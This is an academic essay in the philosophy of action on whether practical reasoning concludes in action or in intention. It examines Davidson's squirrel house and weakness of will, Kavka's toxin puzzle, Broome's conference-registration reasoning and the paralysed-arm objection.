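Millgram thinks the practical syllogisms in *Intention* have a different purpose, which is to show that people are free. He thinks Anscombe built the book like the action at the pump, with each stage of argument placed in a wider one. There are usually several ways to reach an end, so reasons for acting don't compel anyone in the way that facts compel belief. On this reading, the example is meant to bring out the gap between the premises and the eating. The point still holds in the later essay, because the gardener could have tried another fertiliser, whereas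 the forecaster can't choose between forecasts in that way.

Even so, Millgram's contrast is too sharp to fit Anscombe's view in 1974, when she argued that logic cannot force people to believe the consequences of their beliefs either. This kind of freedom also doesn't favour the action view, because someone who has chosen a fertiliser but not yet opened the bag has already exercised it.

Small thinks that Anscombe conceded too much, and that the gardener and the forecaster do not share their premises. He uses an example from Anton Ford. I know that I could disarm a bomb by cutting the wire to the detonator, but I can't tell which wire that is. I can't use this knowledge until I can look at a wire in front of me and think that I can disarm the bomb by cutting *this*. In the same way, the gardener has to recognise the right bag and be able to spread what is in it. Small concludes that the gardener's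 premises connect things she can do, and that having them takes perception and skill. On his view, her reasoning does differ in form from the forecaster's, because of what practical reasoning is for.

One could object that "this wire leads to the detonator" is an ordinary belief that an electrician might use to explain how the bomb works. Small would reply that such a belief becomes a practical premise only when someone can put it to use. If he is right, Broome's observation that acting requires physical ability no longer shows that action isn't part of reasoning, since the gardener already needs some of that ability to have her last premise. Broome can answer that having an ability is different from exercising it, and that the gardener has the premise before she lifts the bag.

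## Davidson's squirrel house: intentions that precede or never reach action

Anscombe started from actions already under way, and the American philosopher Donald Davidson did the same at first. In 1963 he held that acting with an intention needs only a desire and a belief that cause the action in the right way, so a theory of action could do without intention as a separate state. By 1978 he had decided that there is such a state and that practical reasoning can end in it. Two papers in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (second edition 2001) show how his view changed.

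### Brushing one's teeth against one's better judgement

"How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), the earlier paper, describes a man who has just relaxed in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and at his age they decay slowly, so missing one night won't matter much. Getting up would spoil his calm and might cost him a good night's sleep. Everything considered, he judges that he would do better to stay in bed, but he wearily gets up and brushes his teeth.

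Davidson chose a case in which a man follows duty over comfort because philosophers tended to describe weakness of will as appetite overpowering reason. This man isn't overpowered by anything. He gets up on purpose and for a reason, even though he thinks staying put would be better.

Two principles that Davidson finds self-evident make the case puzzling. If you judge it better to do one thing than another, you want to do it more. And if you want to do it more and believe yourself free to do either, you will do it if you do either one intentionally. Together they seem to imply that the case of the man in bed is impossible.

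Davidson blames a picture of practical reasoning that he finds in Aristotle. Someone wants to know the time and realises that looking at his watch will tell him. He can now infer that looking at his watch is desirable, but these are also the conditions under which he looks. Davidson suggests that Aristotle therefore identified drawing the inference with acting, which leaves no room for a man who concludes one thing and does another.

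The picture also fails for people who are not weak-willed. Davidson takes from Aquinas two arguments about the same act. The first is that no fornication is lawful and this would be fornication, so it is not lawful. The second is that pleasure is to be pursued and this would be pleasant, so it is to be pursued. If both arguments are valid, anyone who accepts all four premises must accept conflicting conclusions. Yet people often accept reasons on both sides of a question without contradicting themselves.

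### Conditional and unconditional judgements

Davidson takes his remedy from the theory of evidence. A falling barometer makes it almost certain that it will rain, and a red sky in the evening makes it almost certain that it won't. On an evening with both, we can't conclude that it will almost certainly rain and also almost certainly stay dry. The mistake, as the philosopher of science Carl Hempel had emphasised, is to detach "it will almost certainly rain" from the evidence for it. We can say only that the falling barometer supports a prediction of rain.

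Davidson treats reasons for action in the same way. He writes pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*) to mean that reason *r* makes *a* prima facie better than *b*, or in other words that *r* counts in favour of *a* over *b*. If *a* is staying in bed and *b* is getting up to brush, the man's judgements look like this:

| Kind of judgement | Notation |
|---|---|
| Prima facie, for brushing | pf(*b* is better than *a*, brushing protects his teeth) |
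| Prima facie, for staying in bed | pf(*a* is better than *b*, getting up spoils his calm) |
| All things considered | pf(*a* is better than *b*, *e*) |
| Unconditional | *b* is better than *a* |

Here *e* stands for everything the man knows, believes and values that seems relevant to him. The all-things-considered judgement doesn't follow logically from the ones above it, and Davidson admits that nobody has a formula for adding up reasons. (Nobody has a general one for adding up evidence about the weather either.)

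The judgement based on *e* is still conditional, because it is only about what a certain body of reasons supports. It therefore cannot contradict the unconditional judgement in the last row, which on Davidson's view is the one that goes with the action. The man thinks that his reasons taken together favour staying in bed, but he judges outright that getting up is better, and gets up. He is irrational, though not inconsistent, because he violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that we should perform the action we judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

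Davidson argues that someone can judge that everything he considers relevant favours *a*, and still not judge that *a* is better, because beliefs and values can cause a judgement without being the person's reasons for it. The man can give his reason for brushing his teeth, but he can't say why he let it override his better reasons for staying in bed, and there is something in his own behaviour that he can't understand.

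I suspect that many people who have been in the man's position would deny making the unconditional judgement. They would say they knew perfectly well it was better to stay in bed and got up anyway. Davidson's two principles require him to attribute the judgement to them. In *Intention*, a survey of Davidson's views, Luca Ferrero reports that the paper revived the subject but convinced far fewer philosophers of its positive account.

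The paper does commit Davidson to a view of where practical reasoning ends. Reasoning that stops at a conditional judgement, he writes, is "practical only in its subject, not in its issue." Even the all-things-considered judgement is too early a stopping place. He adds that Aristotle's remark about the conclusion being an action "remains cogent." At this stage he could easily say so, since nothing in the paper separates judging outright that something is better from doing it. (Raz uses weakness of will to defend a different answer, the belief view.)

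### The man who never builds anything

"Intending" (1978) begins with a case of intention without action. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house but never build one, try to build one, or do anything else to get one built. He need not even have thought about it much. Davidson calls this pure intending.

His older theory could not account for this man. It could account for somebody nailing boards together with the intention of building a squirrel house, because that case includes a desire, a belief and an action. But the man intends to build one even without doing any nailing, so his intention must be a state of some kind. And if the state exists before he starts, it would be odd for it to disappear once he picks up the hammer. Davidson gives the example of writing the word "action". As he writes the *a*, he already intends to write the *c*, and his attitude towards the whole word is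 hard to tell apart from the one he had just before he started. Almost anything we do takes time, and while we are doing it we still only intend the rest. In his introduction to the essays, Davidson writes that he had expected intending to be easy to explain in terms of acting with an intention, but that it came to seem "the basic notion on which the others depend."

He then considers several things an intention might be. It isn't a promise or a command to oneself, because a man who changes his mind about the squirrel house doesn't normally owe himself an apology. Nor is it the belief that one will do what one intends. Someone pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may doubt that it is working, but if the copies come out, he made them intentionally. A better argument is that reasons for intending to do something differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. A sailor sees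 a squall coming and intends to reef the mainsail because that will keep the boat from capsizing. These facts are reasons to reef the sail, but they are not in themselves reasons to believe that he will.

The remaining candidate is desire. Davidson wants to go to London next week but doesn't intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wants more. Wanting corresponds to a prima facie judgement, which takes account of only some of one's reasons. Someone who intends to do something has already settled any conflict with their other wants. So Davidson identifies intention with the unconditional judgement from the earlier paper, which he now also calls an "all-out" judgement. This is close to the belief view, but Davidson warns readers not to put any weight on the word "judgement", and he classes intentions with desires and felt duties as pro attitudes, ways of being in favour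 of something.

Davidson now says that the conclusion of practical reasoning may be an action but may also be "the formation of an intention to do something in the future." He teases Aristotle over the man who wants to be warm, believes a house will keep him warm, and straightaway builds one. Davidson still allows that a brief action can be identified with an all-out judgement, though he says his view doesn't depend on this.

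This mixed position looks unstable to me. If the man who eats a sweet and the man who only intends to eat one have both reached an all-out judgement, the simplest view is that both finished reasoning at that point and one of them then ate. Davidson can reply that the eater's judgement and his eating are the same thing. But Davidson believed in intentions as separate states because they are present in action too, and that makes it harder to see why the eater must eat to complete his reasoning.

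The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention calls Davidson's change of mind a "conversion" and notes that most later work has followed him. Philosophers still disagree about what he converted to. Hosseinkhani (2022), in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, stresses that the state of intending isn't a feeling, and that we don't learn of our own intentions by introspection, observation or inference.

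### How to judge an action that does not exist yet

Davidson noticed a difficulty with his proposal. Someone eating a sweet can judge that particular action as a whole and conclude that eating this sweet now is desirable. The man with the squirrel house has no particular action to judge, only a *type* of action, and any type has bad instances. Some sweets are poisonous, for example, so it would be mad to hold that eating something sweet would always be desirable. It is true that eating a sweet would be desirable *in so far as* it is sweet, but this is just a prima facie judgement again, and someone can accept it without intending to eat anything.

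Davidson thinks we could never finish writing the exceptions into an intention, as when someone intends to eat something sweet provided it isn't poisonous. He discusses Paul Grice's example of a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then admits he may not be there because the police want to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by evening. Grice thought the man should have said he intended to go if he wasn't in prison. But the man also won't go if he changes his mind or if something else stops him. If he covers every such case by saying he intends to go if nothing prevents him, he tells us almost nothing.

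Some conditions do belong in an intention. A guest may intend to leave a party early if the music is too loud, and loud music is a reason for her to leave. Being in prison just makes it impossible to go to a concert, so it is not a reason for missing one in this sense.

Davidson's solution is that the all-out judgement covers only actions of the type that fit the person's beliefs about the future. The person doesn't expect to come across a poisoned sweet, so eating one isn't among the things he judges desirable. His beliefs are part of why he has the intention, but they aren't part of what he intends. Similarly, if I intend to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow because I expect to be hungry, it would be less accurate to say that I intend to eat one *if* I am hungry. Davidson compares such an intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable, given what the person now knows and believes.

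This explains how someone can drop an intention on learning that the sweets are poisoned, without having made a mistake in forming it. But the solution works fully only if the person's beliefs already rule out every undesirable way of acting, and someone planning to build a squirrel house is unlikely to have beliefs that complete.

The new account also allows a gap between the all-out judgement and action, which the 1970 paper did not. Suppose a man intends to start building at nine on Saturday. At nine he knows the time but stays on the sofa. He looks weak-willed, but as Ferrero notes, Davidson had located weakness in the step from the all-things-considered judgement to the all-out one, and this man has already taken that step correctly. If an all-out judgement can exist for days without any action, it can presumably also fail to produce one when the time comes.

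### Larry's ten minutes

Davidson's squirrel house shows that a person can intend to do something without ever acting on the intention. It leaves open whether any reasoning ended in that intention, because the person may never have deliberated. Tenenbaum's example of Larry, who died five minutes before he was due to phone the restaurant, is a better test of where reasoning ends, because Larry had reasoned his way to his intention.

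Michael Bratman gives the best-known account of what Larry had during those ten minutes. According to Ferrero, one of Bratman's complaints about Davidson is that he says a lot about how people arrive at intentions but very little about how intentions shape later deliberation and coordination. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman starts from the fact that people have limited time to think and have to coordinate their activities, both with one another and with their own later selves. If they left every question until the moment of action, they would often decide badly or too late. So they settle some questions early, and the intention preserves the decision until they need it.

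We can imagine that, after deciding at 11:45, Larry stops asking himself whether to go out and reconsiders only if something new happens. When a colleague proposes a call at noon, he declines because he has another call to make then. He looks up the restaurant's number and tells a friend to keep the evening free. These actions make sense only if he treats the question of whether to phone as closed.

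Tenenbaum nevertheless replies that Larry never drew an unconditional conclusion. "Practical reasoning comes to a rest only when the action is completed," he writes, and whatever comes earlier belongs to the "intervening chapters." He doesn't give the easier reply that Larry at least *tried* to phone. At 11:45 Larry is not trying to do anything, unless the word is used very loosely.

We can test this reply by imagining that Larry has a neighbour who is still deciding at 11:55 whether to eat out or stay home, and who also dies. Her death plainly cut her reasoning short. Tenenbaum has to say the same of Larry, though he can add that Larry had got further. But if both had lived until noon, she would still have had to make up her mind, while he would only have had to check the time. It is hard to describe this difference without saying that he had finished something she had not.

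A defender of the action view can point out that Larry still had some thinking to do. He might have had to decide what to say if the restaurant was full at eight. Bratman would agree, since he holds that plans are usually partial and that we fill them in as we go. Perhaps, then, Larry was engaged in a single long piece of reasoning that would have ended when he booked the table. But when Larry fills in his plan, he takes the decision to phone as given and asks how to carry it out. Similarly, a mathematician who proves a theorem and then uses it to derive another has reached two conclusions, and her first proof was complete before she began the second.

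Davidson's phrase "interim report" doesn't help the action view, because Larry's intention could be provisional and still be a conclusion. A forecaster who concludes at noon that it will rain may withdraw the forecast at three, when the sky clears, but she still reached a conclusion at noon.

A more radical reply denies that Larry's intention came before his action. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that philosophers inspired by Anscombe have resisted Davidson's change of mind, and that Anscombe herself denies any sharp distinction between "I am doing" something and "I am going to" do it. On this view, Larry may already have been booking a table when he looked up the number, just as Price's friend was already making a cloak while he was bent over his drawings. I find this quite plausible for Larry. It doesn't work for the squirrel house, because Davidson stipulates that the man never does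 anything towards building one. He might well say in June, "I'm building a squirrel house this summer," but in September his neighbours will rightly say that he never started. If defenders of the action view count even him as acting, they are using "action" to mean what everyone else calls an intention.

So I think the action view is wrong about Larry, at least if it claims that no practical reasoning is complete without action. We can learn much less from his case about reasoning that people act on at once. His case is also consistent with Alvarez's suggestion that we decide by acting when the time to act is now, and otherwise decide to act later.

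### A million dollars for an intention

If reasoning can end in an intention, we would expect people to be able to reason their way to any intention they have good reason to form. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which they apparently can't. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

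The money is harder to win than it first looks. If you plan to take it and pour the toxin away, then at midnight you don't intend to drink. You might decide that you will have to drink after all, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But then you notice that by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change which. The contract rules out giving yourself another reason to drink, such as by hiring a hitman to kill you if you refuse, or signing away your fortune to your least favourite political party if you do. It also rules out having a hypnotist implant the intention. Gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin" doesn't give you the intention either.

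This is awkward for the intention view. I might reason that I want a million dollars and will get it if I intend to drink the toxin, and so form that intention. Forming it would be a means to the money. If practical reasoning concludes in an intention, it is unclear why the prize can't be one of its premises.

The action view has a quick answer. Anscombe held that the premises show the point of an action, and the prize gives drinking no point. Someone who reasons about what to do tomorrow afternoon will find that drinking would bring a day's illness and no benefit.

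Defenders of the intention view can also accept Kavka's own answer. He describes intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons to *act*, and he cites Davidson's "Intending" as a generally congenial account. On that account, to intend to drink is to judge all-out that drinking would be desirable, given what one expects, and the prize is no evidence that it would be. Kavka concludes that we can't form intentions at will, because our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as our evidence limits what we can believe.

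The comparison with belief seems to me to remove most of the difficulty. If the billionaire offered a million dollars for believing that the moon is made of cheese, you would have an excellent reason to want the belief but no way of reasoning to it. Theoretical reasoning still ends in belief, even though only evidence about the moon could support this one. In the same way, practical reasoning could end in an intention even if only facts about the action supported it.

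Nishi Shah, in "How Action Governs Intention" (2008), offers an explanation of why intentions are like this. It parallels what one can say about beliefs, that to ask whether to believe something is to ask whether it is true. Shah argues that reasons for action determine the reasons for intending, which is why people can deliberate their way to an intention only by considering whether to perform the intended action. You may begin by asking whether to *intend* to drink the toxin, but to answer by deliberating you have to consider whether to *drink* it, and the money is irrelevant to that question.

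Philosophers often call the prize a "state-given" reason, meaning that it comes from the benefits of being in the state of intending, and not from anything good about the thing intended. Semerani (2024), in *The Toxin Puzzle and Its Implications for a Theory of Intention*, discusses this explanation among several others. But a case of Howard Sobel's suggests that state-given reasons can sometimes lead someone to an intention. As Mintoff recounts in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Sobel offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand him the red pencil in five minutes. He will pay at once, and he doesn't care whether you later hand it over. It seems that a rational person could form this intention and take the nickel.

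The obvious difference is that handing over a pencil does you no harm. Kavka allows for this, since he says you can't intend to do what you have no reason to do "at least when you have substantial reasons not to." When you have no reason against an action, you may be able simply to pick it, as you pick one of two identical tins in a shop, and the nickel gives you a motive for picking now. If that is right, the nickel explains why you made up your mind but still isn't a premise that supports handing over the pencil.

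If people do form such intentions and act on them, a further problem arises. Mele asks in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* whether the action could be intentional even though the person has no reason to perform it. If it could, it is a mistake to define intentional action as action done for a reason, as both Anscombe and the early Davidson come close to doing.

Other philosophers think you can win the million because they think drinking could be rational. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, examines the strategy of arguing that if drinking is rational, you can intend to do it. David Gauthier, for example, holds that you may rationally stick to a plan if adopting and carrying it out leaves you better off than never having adopted it. A million dollars and a day of illness is better than neither. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*,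 criticises Gauthier's proposal and a related one by Edward McClennen. I think the trouble is that on the afternoon itself you can keep the million and avoid the illness, and you know this at midnight. But even on this strategy, you can form the intention only because drinking is rational, so the prize does not directly support the conclusion.

Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So Why Can't You Intend to Drink the Toxin?*, appeals to what could motivate you, and considers it a false start to say that reasons for forming an intention must be reasons to act as intended. An ordinary person who deliberates can see that nothing would explain her drinking the toxin tomorrow, and this stops her from forming the intention. His account allows that some unusual agents can form it. If he is right, the limit on what we can intend comes from our expectations about our own motives, and the parallel with evidence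 for beliefs is looser than Kavka thought.

Tenenbaum mentions the toxin only in a footnote, as an exception to a principle he uses against the intention view. The principle is that, unless an intention has benefits of its own, we can be justified in having it only if we are justified in carrying it out. Supporters of the intention view can accept this, since it is roughly what Kavka and Shah say. It means that an intention has to be justified by the reasons for the action, as a belief has to be justified by evidence that it is true. To show that reasoning cannot stop at the intention, Tenenbaum needs the further claim that the reasons Larry had at 11:45 were not yet enough to justify making the call.

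## Broome's conference registration: reasoning from one intention to another

Even if an intention needs the same justification as the action intended, a defender of the intention view still has to explain how anyone reaches an intention by reasoning. John Broome has worked out an account in detail, and he has changed his mind about an important part of it. In his main example, you intend to attend a conference. You learn that you have to register in advance, and you come to intend to register:

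| Attitude | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Intending | I shall attend the conference | Premise |
| Believing | If I do not register in advance, I shall not attend the conference | Premise |
| Intending | I shall register in advance | Conclusion |

Small's table for the Jersey cow listed the farmer's end as an objective, whereas here it is in a premise. But Broome avoids the mistake Anscombe complained about, because "I intend to attend" doesn't appear in the middle column. You reason from what you intend, not from the fact that you intend it. In *Précis* (2016), his summary of *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome also rejects the popular view that a reasoner needs a further belief about which attitudes she ought to have.

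### When a mental process counts as reasoning

For Broome, reasoning is a mental process in which some of your attitudes cause you to acquire a new one, though not every such process is reasoning. Thinking about the registration fee might remind you of the electricity bill and cause you to intend to pay it, but you wouldn't have derived that intention from anything.

Broome therefore adds two conditions, which he states only for conscious reasoning. You must be conscious of what you believe or intend, and you must derive the new content by following a rule. In the conference case, the rule might be "from intending *p* and believing that if *p* then *q*, derive intending *q*." The rule has to mention the attitudes as well as the propositions, because someone who merely believes she will attend, since her boss always drags her along, has the same proposition in mind but can't use it in the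 same way. Broome calls a proposition together with the type of attitude you have towards it a "marked content", and he says that you must be conscious of your attending the conference "in an intending way."

You can follow a rule without being able to state it, as people do when they speak grammatically. The rule can also be a bad one. Someone who infers *p* from *q* and "if *p* then *q*" is reasoning, though incorrectly.

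### Taking something as true and making it true

Broome's early theory explains why the conference reasoning would be correct in terms of the contents of intentions and beliefs. An intention to register can't be true or false, but its content, that you will register, can. To believe a proposition is to take it as true, and to intend it is to set yourself to make it true. You intend to attend, and you believe that you won't attend unless you register. The contents of that intention and belief together entail that you will register. So if your belief is true, you can do what you intend only if you register, and you come to intend that too.

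In *Instrumental reasoning*, Broome (2000) concluded that practical reasoning, like theoretical reasoning, is correct if its content is a valid derivation. Broome (2002) developed this idea in *Practical reasoning*, adding that the premises rationally require the conclusion without giving you a reason for it. If attending the conference is a foolish plan, intending to attend doesn't give you a reason to register, and you could equally well drop the plan.

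Broome's account would have neatly answered the demand that premises support their conclusion. It needs no special logic of practical reasoning, a point on which Broome agreed with what Anscombe wrote in 1974. Christian Piller, replying to Broome in *Normative practical reasoning*, doubted that formal relations between contents could make reasoning correct.

### The handbag sellers in Venice

Broome came to doubt it too, and in *Replies* (2015) he calls his earlier view "a bad mistake." Suppose you intend to visit Venice, and you believe that if you do, people selling handbags will pester you. You would be right to conclude that they will pester you. But you would hardly form an intention to be pestered, even though the reasoning has the same form as in the conference case. Although taking some propositions as true gives you grounds for taking their consequences as true, you can set out to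 make something true without setting out to bring about everything that comes with it.

The conference reasoning is therefore incorrect, unless you are relying on premises you haven't stated. Perhaps you are bad at filling in forms and have left your registration to your secretary. You still believe that you won't attend without being registered, but you can't correctly conclude by intending to register. Or perhaps you can get there only in the car of an efficient colleague, who will make sure that you register. You would then register as a side effect of getting the lift, not in order to attend.

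Broome repairs the example by replacing the belief in the table with two stronger ones:

- Registering is a *means implied by* attending. If you did not register, then because of that you would not attend.
- Registering is *up to you*. If you did not intend to register, then because of that you would not register.

Being pestered by sellers fails the first condition, since you would still get to Venice if they left you alone. Registration fails the second if your secretary is handling it. A means can be implied without being strictly necessary. For example, you might believe you would stay at home if you didn't take the train, even though you know there is also a bus.

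### Permission in place of validity

Broome now explains what makes practical reasoning correct by appealing to what he calls basing permissions, rather than to validity. Your reasoning is correct when rationality permits you to base the conclusion-attitude on the premise-attitudes, and you follow a rule that corresponds to this permission.

Broome first appealed to a requirement of rationality that if you intend an end, and believe that some means is implied by it and is up to you now, then you intend the means. But you could also satisfy this requirement by reasoning backwards: you intend to attend the conference and don't intend to register, so you stop believing that attending requires registering. It would be absurd to call that correct reasoning. Kieran Setiya also pointed out a problem with timing. The requirement applies only when you believe that you must form the intention now or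 never, and since reasoning takes time, by then it is too late to start. Someone who registers weeks early has reasoned well, even though the requirement did not yet apply to her.

Broome applies the same standard to belief. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of arithmetic. You still couldn't correctly infer the conjecture directly from the axioms without knowing that it follows from them.

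Broome's statements of the view have therefore changed over time. In 2000 and 2002, he held that valid contents made both kinds of reasoning correct. In *The Unity of Reasoning?* (2009), he described the two processes as very different. By 2013 he was stressing the parallels again, but now he based them on permissions.

This explains much less than the early theory did. Broome admits that he is saying little more than that reasoning is correct if rationality permits it, and he calls the missing account of where permissions come from "a serious gap." He can say that rationality never permits you to base a belief on other beliefs unless its content may be inferred from theirs, but he has no parallel condition for intentions. He even accepts that someone can reason correctly from believing that she ought to take a break to intending to take one, although "I ought to" doesn't entail "I shall."

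Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way suggest that the point of reasoning is to get from correct attitudes to further correct attitudes. Roughly, it is correct to intend something if it is up to you and you are permitted to do it. Broome replies with an example in which you may have lunch at Carla's, to the left, or at Mario's, to the right. Intending to turn either way is then correct, but if you intend to eat at Carla's, reasoning should get you to turn left. Broome concludes that reasoning has to make your attitudes fit one another.

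Anscombe's standard deals with the Venice example more directly. The premises show no point in being pestered, because being pestered doesn't help you get there. A defender of the intention view could borrow this standard and say that the premises show the point of what you intend, though Broome doesn't do this.

### Why Broome excludes actions

On Broome's account, reasoning leads from attitudes to an attitude, and registering for a conference isn't an attitude. As with Fink's similar definition, an opponent will ask why she should accept this. Besides his remark about physical ability, Broome argues from the nature of rationality. Imagine two people in the same state of mind, both intending the same act of kindness. One does it, and something unexpected stops the other. Broome says that they are equally rational, since rationality depends only on the mind. Similarly, if you intend to get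 on a bus by ten but your watch is slow, you may not even try to get on by then, but this doesn't make you irrational, because the fault is in your watch.

A defender of the action view can accept both verdicts, since being interrupted doesn't make anyone irrational. The person who was stopped may be just as rational as the other, even if she didn't finish her reasoning.

In *Rationality, Capacity and Inference*, Gjelsvik (2015) objects to how Broome frames the question. Broome begins his book by asking how believing that you ought to do something can cause you to intend to do it. To avoid the mind–body problem, he doesn't ask how the belief can cause a bodily movement, so his question is "about your mind only." Gjelsvik thinks Broome can set that problem aside without deciding in advance that reasoning ends in an intention.

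In Gjelsvik's alternative, a woman is driving to Stockholm. She believes that if she is driving to Stockholm, she is turning left at crossing X, and that this is crossing X, so she turns left. Her driving is a premise and her turning is the conclusion. A passenger could predict the turn using a theoretical argument with the same contents.

Broome replies with the handbag sellers because Gjelsvik also holds that valid contents make practical reasoning correct. The example counts against that claim. If the driver is going to Stockholm, she is also wearing out her tyres, but she doesn't conclude anything by wearing them out. The example doesn't show that turning left can't be a conclusion, though. Gjelsvik could add that turning left is a means implied by getting to Stockholm and is up to her, and still treat the turn itself as the conclusion. Broome's case against the action view therefore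 depends mainly on his point about physical ability.

### Does the end have to be intended?

Other philosophers think practical reasoning has different starting points. Anscombe requires only that the person wants the end. Small reports that Eric Wiland, like Gjelsvik, thinks practical reasoning starts from an action, and that Jonathan Dancy thinks all reasoning starts from what the reasoner believes.

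Broome's framework allows for desires. He treats Robert Browning's line about wishing to be in England in April as expressing a proposition marked as desired. But his permission for instrumental reasoning begins with an intention, and there is a good case for this. Suppose you would like to attend the conference but would also like to spend that week at home. Until you have decided, it would be premature to intend to register as a means to attending. You might register to keep the option open, but then you already intend to keep it open.

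"I shall attend the conference; if I do not register, I shall not attend; so I shall register" can express a plan or a prediction. Broome also thinks that people who intend to do something normally believe they will do it. So it seems you could start from the belief that you will attend, rather than the intention, and reach "I shall register" by ordinary logic, without any practical reasoning.

Broome accepts the logic but denies that you can always complete the reasoning. If you think registering is up to you now, and you don't yet intend to do it, you won't believe that you will register. He compares this to someone who learns that platypuses lay eggs and believes that egg-layers aren't mammals, but is so sure that platypuses are mammals that she can't conclude that they aren't. In the conference case, you have to form the intention first, and the belief comes with it.

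He also argues that intentions don't always come with such beliefs. In July you learn that the shops will be closed on the last Friday in August, so you form an intention to shop on the Thursday of that week. By early August you have forgotten this, and if anyone asked, you would say that you'll be shopping on Friday as usual. You still have the intention, because when the week comes you will remember and go on Thursday. Broome adapts the case from Bratman and uses it against "cognitivism", the view that the rational requirements on our intentions derive from those on our beliefs. Someone who has forgotten her intention could fail to intend the means to her end without having inconsistent beliefs.

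### "That I register" or "to register"?

Broome takes the content of your intention to be a proposition, that you will register. On the alternative view, you intend an act, to register, which other people can also intend and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention gives an argument for this view, drawn from Annette Baier and Michael Thompson. We can usually turn "I intend that *p*" into "I intend to bring it about that *p*", but it is hard to go the other way, for example from "I intend to go home". "I intend that I go home" sounds like a policy of going home regularly, and "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that I don't care whether I get there by my own efforts.

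In reply, some philosophers propose "I intend that I will get home by going home", which is awkward but seems to cover the case. Propositions are also useful when what someone intends is complicated. I may intend not to be hit by a car on the way home, or intend to have either a drink with dinner or dessert afterwards, but not both. In each case it is hard to name a single act that I intend.

Broome's own defence comes from a discussion of "ought". In his example, Letizia believes that she has perfect command over all donkey owners, and that it is her responsibility that the owner of a certain dead donkey buries it. Broome says that if she is rational, she intends that the owner buries it. She need not bury it herself. An opponent will say that she intends *to get* the owner to bury it. Broome claims more generally that we can use a proposition to express everything we say with "ought to",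 but not the other way round. He thinks English grammar is weak evidence about what oughts are.

Lucy Campbell, in *Propositionalism about intention* (2018), argues that philosophers have mostly assumed the propositional view without defending it, and that they should bear the burden of proof. McDowell suggests a third view in *What is the content of an intention in action?* (2010), that when you are already filling in the form, the content of your intention is what you would say to express it, "I am registering."

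This dispute about the contents of intentions would have mattered a great deal to Broome in 2000, because only something true or false can follow validly from premises, and "to register" is neither. It matters less to his later theory, since rationality could permit someone who intends *to attend* to intend *to register*, whatever the right view of their contents. Taking acts as contents doesn't establish the action view. Some of its defenders hold that we can intend only acts because intending is already being on the way to acting. But as the encyclopedia entry points out, someone who thinks that intentions are mental states can explain this differently, by saying that intentions serve to guide what we do and that only something we can do can be guided in this way.

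### Does anyone reason like this?

Few people who register for a conference go through anything like Broome's premises in words. They may not even have the beliefs he requires, such as the belief that they won't register unless they intend to. Broome may therefore be describing a logical reconstruction of reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

Broome means to describe a real process, or he wouldn't worry that reasoning takes time. But he doesn't think that the process has to take place in words, or that we form all our intentions by reasoning. When you come to believe that you ought to take a break, you may simply find yourself intending to take one, which he attributes to automatic processes. By contrast, he holds that reasoning is something you do, because the rule you follow guides you by setting a standard of correctness.

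Broome's appeal to beliefs about what is "up to me" is harder to defend as a description of how people actually reason. Gjelsvik reports that Broome finds it hard to say that everyone who reasons has beliefs about intending, and uses "up to me" as a simpler substitute for people who lack the concept of intention. Gjelsvik doubts that the phrase means the same thing. It could be true that I wouldn't take a break without intending to, even if it weren't up to me whether I intended to.

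An academic who absent-mindedly fills in the form for her fiftieth conference is registering in order to attend, but by Broome's standard she may not have done any conscious reasoning. Anscombe doesn't face this difficulty, because her practical syllogism doesn't depend on what the agent is thinking.

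## The paralysed arm: whether reasoning is complete without movement

Broome's main point against the action view was that reasoning alone can get us no closer to acting than intending, because acting also takes physical ability. Philosophers usually support this point with an example in which someone unexpectedly loses that ability. In Brunero's version, you want more light to read by, as before, and you form the intention to flip the switch, but your arm has just become paralysed and doesn't move.

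It matters that you had no evidence this would happen, because if you had known about your arm, you should have planned to use the other one. As things are, you have settled on a means that won't work, but you aren't irrational, because on the usual accounts instrumental rationality concerns the means you *believe* you need.

The objection to the action view goes like this:

1. If the action view is right, your reasoning is complete only once you flip the switch.
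2. You don't flip the switch, because your arm is paralysed.
3. But your reasoning is complete. You had nothing left to work out, and you made no mistake.
4. So practical reasoning can be complete without the action.
5. Someone whose arm works reasons just as you did, so her reasoning is also complete before her arm moves.

Without the last step, one could hold that reasoning normally ends in action and ends earlier only when the reasoner is unlucky.

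Brunero supports the claim that your reasoning is complete with a comparison. Suppose your arm is fine but a sudden mental block keeps you from forming the intention at all. In that case, he thinks, your reasoning really is incomplete. Jonathan Dancy, who defends the action view, points out that you might be equally blameless in both cases, since some malicious manipulator could have caused the block as well as the paralysis. Brunero grants this but replies that blame isn't the issue. Something has gone wrong with your reasoning in one case and not in the other. (Raz disagrees, and thinks that the objection defeats the intention view too.)

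### Stopped on the way to buy coffee

An everyday distraction can make the same point as paralysis. Someone wants caffeine, weighs the pros and cons of various drinks, and decides to buy a coffee. A friend stops him on his way to the coffee shop to discuss something urgent, or he wanders into a bookshop, and he never buys the coffee. Walking part of the way was an action, but his reasons supported getting a coffee, which he didn't do. Brunero thinks he had finished reasoning before he was sidetracked, and explains this with Bratman's idea that intentions let completed deliberation influence what we do later.

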